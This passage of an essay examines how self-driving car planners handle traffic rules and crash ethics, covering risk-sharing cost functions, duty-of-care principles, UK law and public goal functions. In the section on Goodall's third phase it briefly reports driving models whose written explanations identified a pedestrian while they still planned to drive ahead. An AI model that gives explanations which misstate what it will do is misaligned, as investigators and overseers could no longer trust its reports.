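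The planner also minimizes violations only over the few seconds it looks ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car that begins to overtake a long truck before a sign that forbids overtaking. The car complies with the rules at every step until it nears the sign, when it may have no room to finish overtaking or to drop back. The paper proposes predicting such violations before they become unavoidable.

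nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals. They want national regulations to settle the most important priorities, with human safety at the top. That would at least make the ranking visible, so people could object to it before a crash.

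### Sharing out the risk

A planner that minimises total harm can put all of the danger on one person. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that also accounts for how the danger is shared. For each path, it calculates a separate risk for each road user, measuring harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

The harm is the estimated chance of a serious injury, which they derived from US crash records:

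$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the road user's sudden change of speed, $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact occurs, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fitted to the records. People in vehicles have a different curve from pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out property damage, age and sex, but it includes mass, which affects $\Delta v$, so the planner could still favor one vehicle over another because of its weight.

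The planner first sets aside every path whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no other path is available. It scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk part is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where each $w$ is a weight. $J_B$ is the average risk, $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and $J_M$ is based on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

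The table shows the first two parts at work, with equal weights and invented risks.

| Path | Cyclist | Car's occupant | Van driver | Total risk | $J_B$ | $J_E$ | $J_B + J_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Move towards the van | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

This planner moves towards the van so that no one bears a risk of 6, even though this makes the total risk somewhat higher. A planner that only minimised total risk would pass close to the cyclist.

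Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. They took some scenarios from recorded traffic and designed others to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk.

The analysis focused on the 100 highest risks for each group, because most risks were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for everybody. The new planner gave other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, much lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because they have no protection.

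The simulated crashes were less conclusive. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell, but total harm to everyone outside the car was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small number of crashes. The other road users also couldn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The simulations are fair evidence that a planner can protect other people with little added harm to the car's occupants, which Tolksdorf and colleagues also found, but they aren't evidence about whether cars should give less protection to people who break the rules.

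### When fairness makes someone worse off

Followed literally, the equality term rewards making the safest person less safe. Suppose that on one path a cyclist faces a risk of 6 and the car's occupant faces none. The average risk is 3 and the difference is 6, so the two terms add up to 9. On another path, both face a risk of 6. The average is 6 and the difference is 0, so the total is 6. The planner chooses the second path, which endangers the occupant without making the cyclist any safer.

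Philosophers call it levelling down when equality is increased by making someone worse off and no one better off. With $n$ road users, raising the risk of the single safest person by one unit raises the average risk by $1/n$ but lowers the average difference in risk between people by $2/n$. If $w_B$ is the weight on the average and $w_E$ the weight on the difference, this improves the planner's score whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations, so their planner had this fault, although travel time and comfort may have kept it from affecting the planner's choices. Keeping $w_E$ below half of $w_B$ would remove the fault.

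The responsibility term has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues want the planner to give less weight to a responsible person's risk but never to gain by increasing it. However, their formula divides the total risk by the number of road users without also dividing the reduction for responsibility. With four road users, a quarter of each person's risk is added to the score, but a responsibility of 0.3 subtracts 0.3 of that person's risk. Software that applied the formula as printed would therefore score better by endangering that person. This is probably a slip, since the text clearly describes a different rule.

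The term for the worst harm could make a car avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible crash by accepting a substantial chance of a moderate one. The maximum acceptable risk should prevent this in most cases, but a limit that applies to one manoeuvre at a time doesn't cap the risk of a whole trip. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and a car made 50 manoeuvres just below it, the risk for the trip would be about 1 in 200. And if every path on a crowded street exceeded the limit, travel time would no longer count in the planner's choice, and the car might stay where it was. Geisslinger and colleagues don't set the limit or the final weights, which they think society should agree on.

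### A duty of care

Some lawyers and engineers would give up trying to calculate the best crash. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, base their rules on the duty of care in US law. The work came from Gerdes's collaboration with Ford. Its main principles are:

1. The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
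2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid or soften an imminent collision, but only if it has no lawful way to do so, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else is put at risk.
3. Otherwise it must obey explicit traffic rules. Where the law calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", it may do what keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

The second principle follows the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

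Courts have also interpreted some of the words that software can't interpret. A Texas court ruled in 2016 that leaving a lane is not an offence when it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. The ruling helps with Lin's example of the branch, although it was about staying in a single lane, not crossing a double yellow line.

To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the car. Another road user inside the outermost boundary may force the car into an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The middle boundary marks the smallest distance that still satisfies the duty of care. The innermost boundary encloses the car plus a margin for sensor error, and the car treats anything predicted to cross it as an imminent collision.

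Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and then returns to its lane. If a vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can.

This prevents most of the targeting described in the earlier sections. The car never compares helmets, prices or numbers of passengers, and it doesn't swerve into the bus in the tunnel. People already in its path stay at risk, but no one else is put in danger.

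A car that follows this rule literally can still do a great deal of harm. It would hit the drunk man in Goodall's imagined lawsuit to avoid denting an empty vehicle, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity. It might even hit him to avoid a near miss, because the rule forbids an evasive path that brings anyone else inside the middle boundary. If the duty of care required a gap of 1 metre and the car could pass an oncoming vehicle with only 80 centimetres to spare, it would have to stay in its lane. D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that an overly cautious boundary could rule out workable escapes. A better version would allow a narrow gap when the alternative was hitting someone.

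They also accept that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome and that strictly obeying traffic law may slow the car down. Where a law seems pointless, they want companies to take it up with regulators instead of deciding for themselves which laws to obey. This is more open than adjusting a hidden penalty, but it doesn't help a passenger who is stuck in the meantime.

Gerdes, in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, argues that the duty of care human drivers owe already determines how safe a self-driving car must be. But that duty was designed for people. Courts don't expect a startled driver to compare several escape routes in half a second, though a computer can do this. Holding the computer to the human standard would lose some lives that its speed could save.

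### Careful and competent drivers in the UK

British law uses a similar standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do, and dangerous if it falls far below that and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the idea to software by requiring the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. At the start of 2026 the government was still developing these principles, and it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

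"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average". Suppose careless drivers do 10% of all driving and crash five times as often per mile as careful ones. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the careful rate, so a car that only matched the average would not meet the higher standard.

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked in 2018 when a self-driving car should be allowed to break two particular rules. They received 178 responses, and Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) review the published ones in *Ethics of automated vehicles*.

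Some respondents would never allow speeding, partly because any tolerance would become the real limit. Others would allow it to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives, or to slow down smoothly where the limit drops. One proposal was to allow it for no more than 5 or 10 seconds. A car that followed this rule literally could speed for 10 seconds, slow down for 1 and start again, which would put it over the limit 91% of the time.

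Most respondents would allow a self-driving car to mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because of the danger to people who can't easily get out of the way, such as children and disabled people. British law already excuses drivers who leave the road to save a life or meet a similar emergency, but a self-driving car still has to recognise when there is such an emergency.

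### Goals set in public

Reed and colleagues conclude from these disagreements that companies shouldn't decide such matters alone. Writing an exception for every situation is impossible, and a network that learns from examples can't provide a justification for its choices. They propose that governments consult the public and then set "ethical goal functions", formulas that give each possible action a value. The car would break a traffic rule when doing so scored better under the formula. An international body would design the framework, each country would choose its own values, and governments would revise them with experience.

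They reject an alternative called the "ethical knob", which would let passengers choose how far the car favours them over other people. A passenger who chose the selfish setting might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have survived.

A public formula would prevent manufacturers from quietly favouring their customers, and would let people criticise the calculations in the patents and cost functions described in earlier sections. But it is still a cost function with the sign reversed, so it can have any fault that a company's formula can, and voters might not notice. Reed and colleagues want governments to test each formula in simulation before adopting it. This is the most valuable part of the proposal, because people are much better at recognising a bad result than at predicting it from a formula. The sanity checks that Knox and colleagues devised for reward functions could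 serve the same purpose.

### Goodall's three phases

Goodall combined several of these ideas in a three-phase plan. In the first phase, experts agree on open rules for minimising overall damage, choosing injury over death and property damage over injury, and protecting vulnerable people foremost. In the second, software learns from people who score possible crash decisions without time pressure, but it must follow the rules from the first phase. In the third, the software explains its decisions in ordinary language so investigators can correct its mistakes.

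The first-phase rules would still fail if read literally. Goodall showed that a car minimising overall damage would target the helmeted rider. If preferring injury to death is an absolute ranking, the car would paralyse fifty people to save one life. His plan relies on the later phases to correct such results, but the learned software is not allowed to override the rules that cause them.

Goodall's fallback for conflicting rules and uncertain cases, "brake and evade", is sensible but incomplete as a rule. It doesn't specify how hard to brake when a motorcyclist is close behind, or what the car may steer towards. Because a planner always has some uncertainty, a car that followed the fallback literally might brake and swerve constantly. A safer rule would be to brake in the lane as hard as the traffic behind allows, and to steer only into space that the sensors show to be empty.

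The third phase is harder than it sounded in 2014. Goodall noted then that simple rules can't accurately represent every decision a network makes. Two driving models described in the first section often identified a pedestrian in their written explanations but usually still planned to continue ahead. An investigator who had only those explanations would have concluded that the software was working.

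### Why vague standards are hard to program, test and enforce

The main objection to standards such as "reasonable care" is that a computer can't follow them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that a planner can directly enforce a rule written as an inequality, such as a minimum following distance. "Reasonable and prudent" isn't an inequality, and D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that someone must turn it into a number. If an engineer chooses a two-second following distance, the car applies that rule as literally as any other. The standard therefore leaves the engineer to make a choice that the legislature would otherwise have made, and fewer people can see how it was made.

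Testing is difficult because nobody has measured how often a careful and competent driver crashes. With the average US driver as the benchmark, the calculation Goodall cites required 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If the average driver crashes 1.4 times as often as a careful one, as in the example above, the distance rises to 420 million miles. Each major software update could also make some of the old evidence irrelevant.

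Police never see most small offences by human drivers, but a self-driving car records every one it commits. Reed and colleagues ask whether prosecutors should then bring a charge each time, and what that would do to the courts. Serious cases may never produce a ruling. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, observes that the few US lawsuits over such crashes had been settled or dismissed on technical grounds, or were still pending. Even when an appeals court rules, its decision binds only one state.

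These are good reasons not to rely on a standard alone, but a standard is still useful because people can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. No one at Cruise had written a rule about a pedestrian trapped under the car, yet the company's own consultants could still compare what the car did with what an alert human driver would have done. Engineers could use the standard the same way before a crash, by running their exact rules through thousands of simulated situations and asking whether a careful driver would have done what the car did.

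Fodouop proposes that NHTSA use the cars' own sensor records to reconstruct each crash in simulation, then tighten its standards to prevent a repeat. When Fodouop wrote, NHTSA was asking manufacturers to describe crashes in a text box on a form, although a car's sensors could record a terabyte of data in under an hour. The proposal would give regulators precise rules that improve with experience. But if only crashes prompted revisions, the rules would never improve for cases where a stopped car delays an ambulance carrying a patient.
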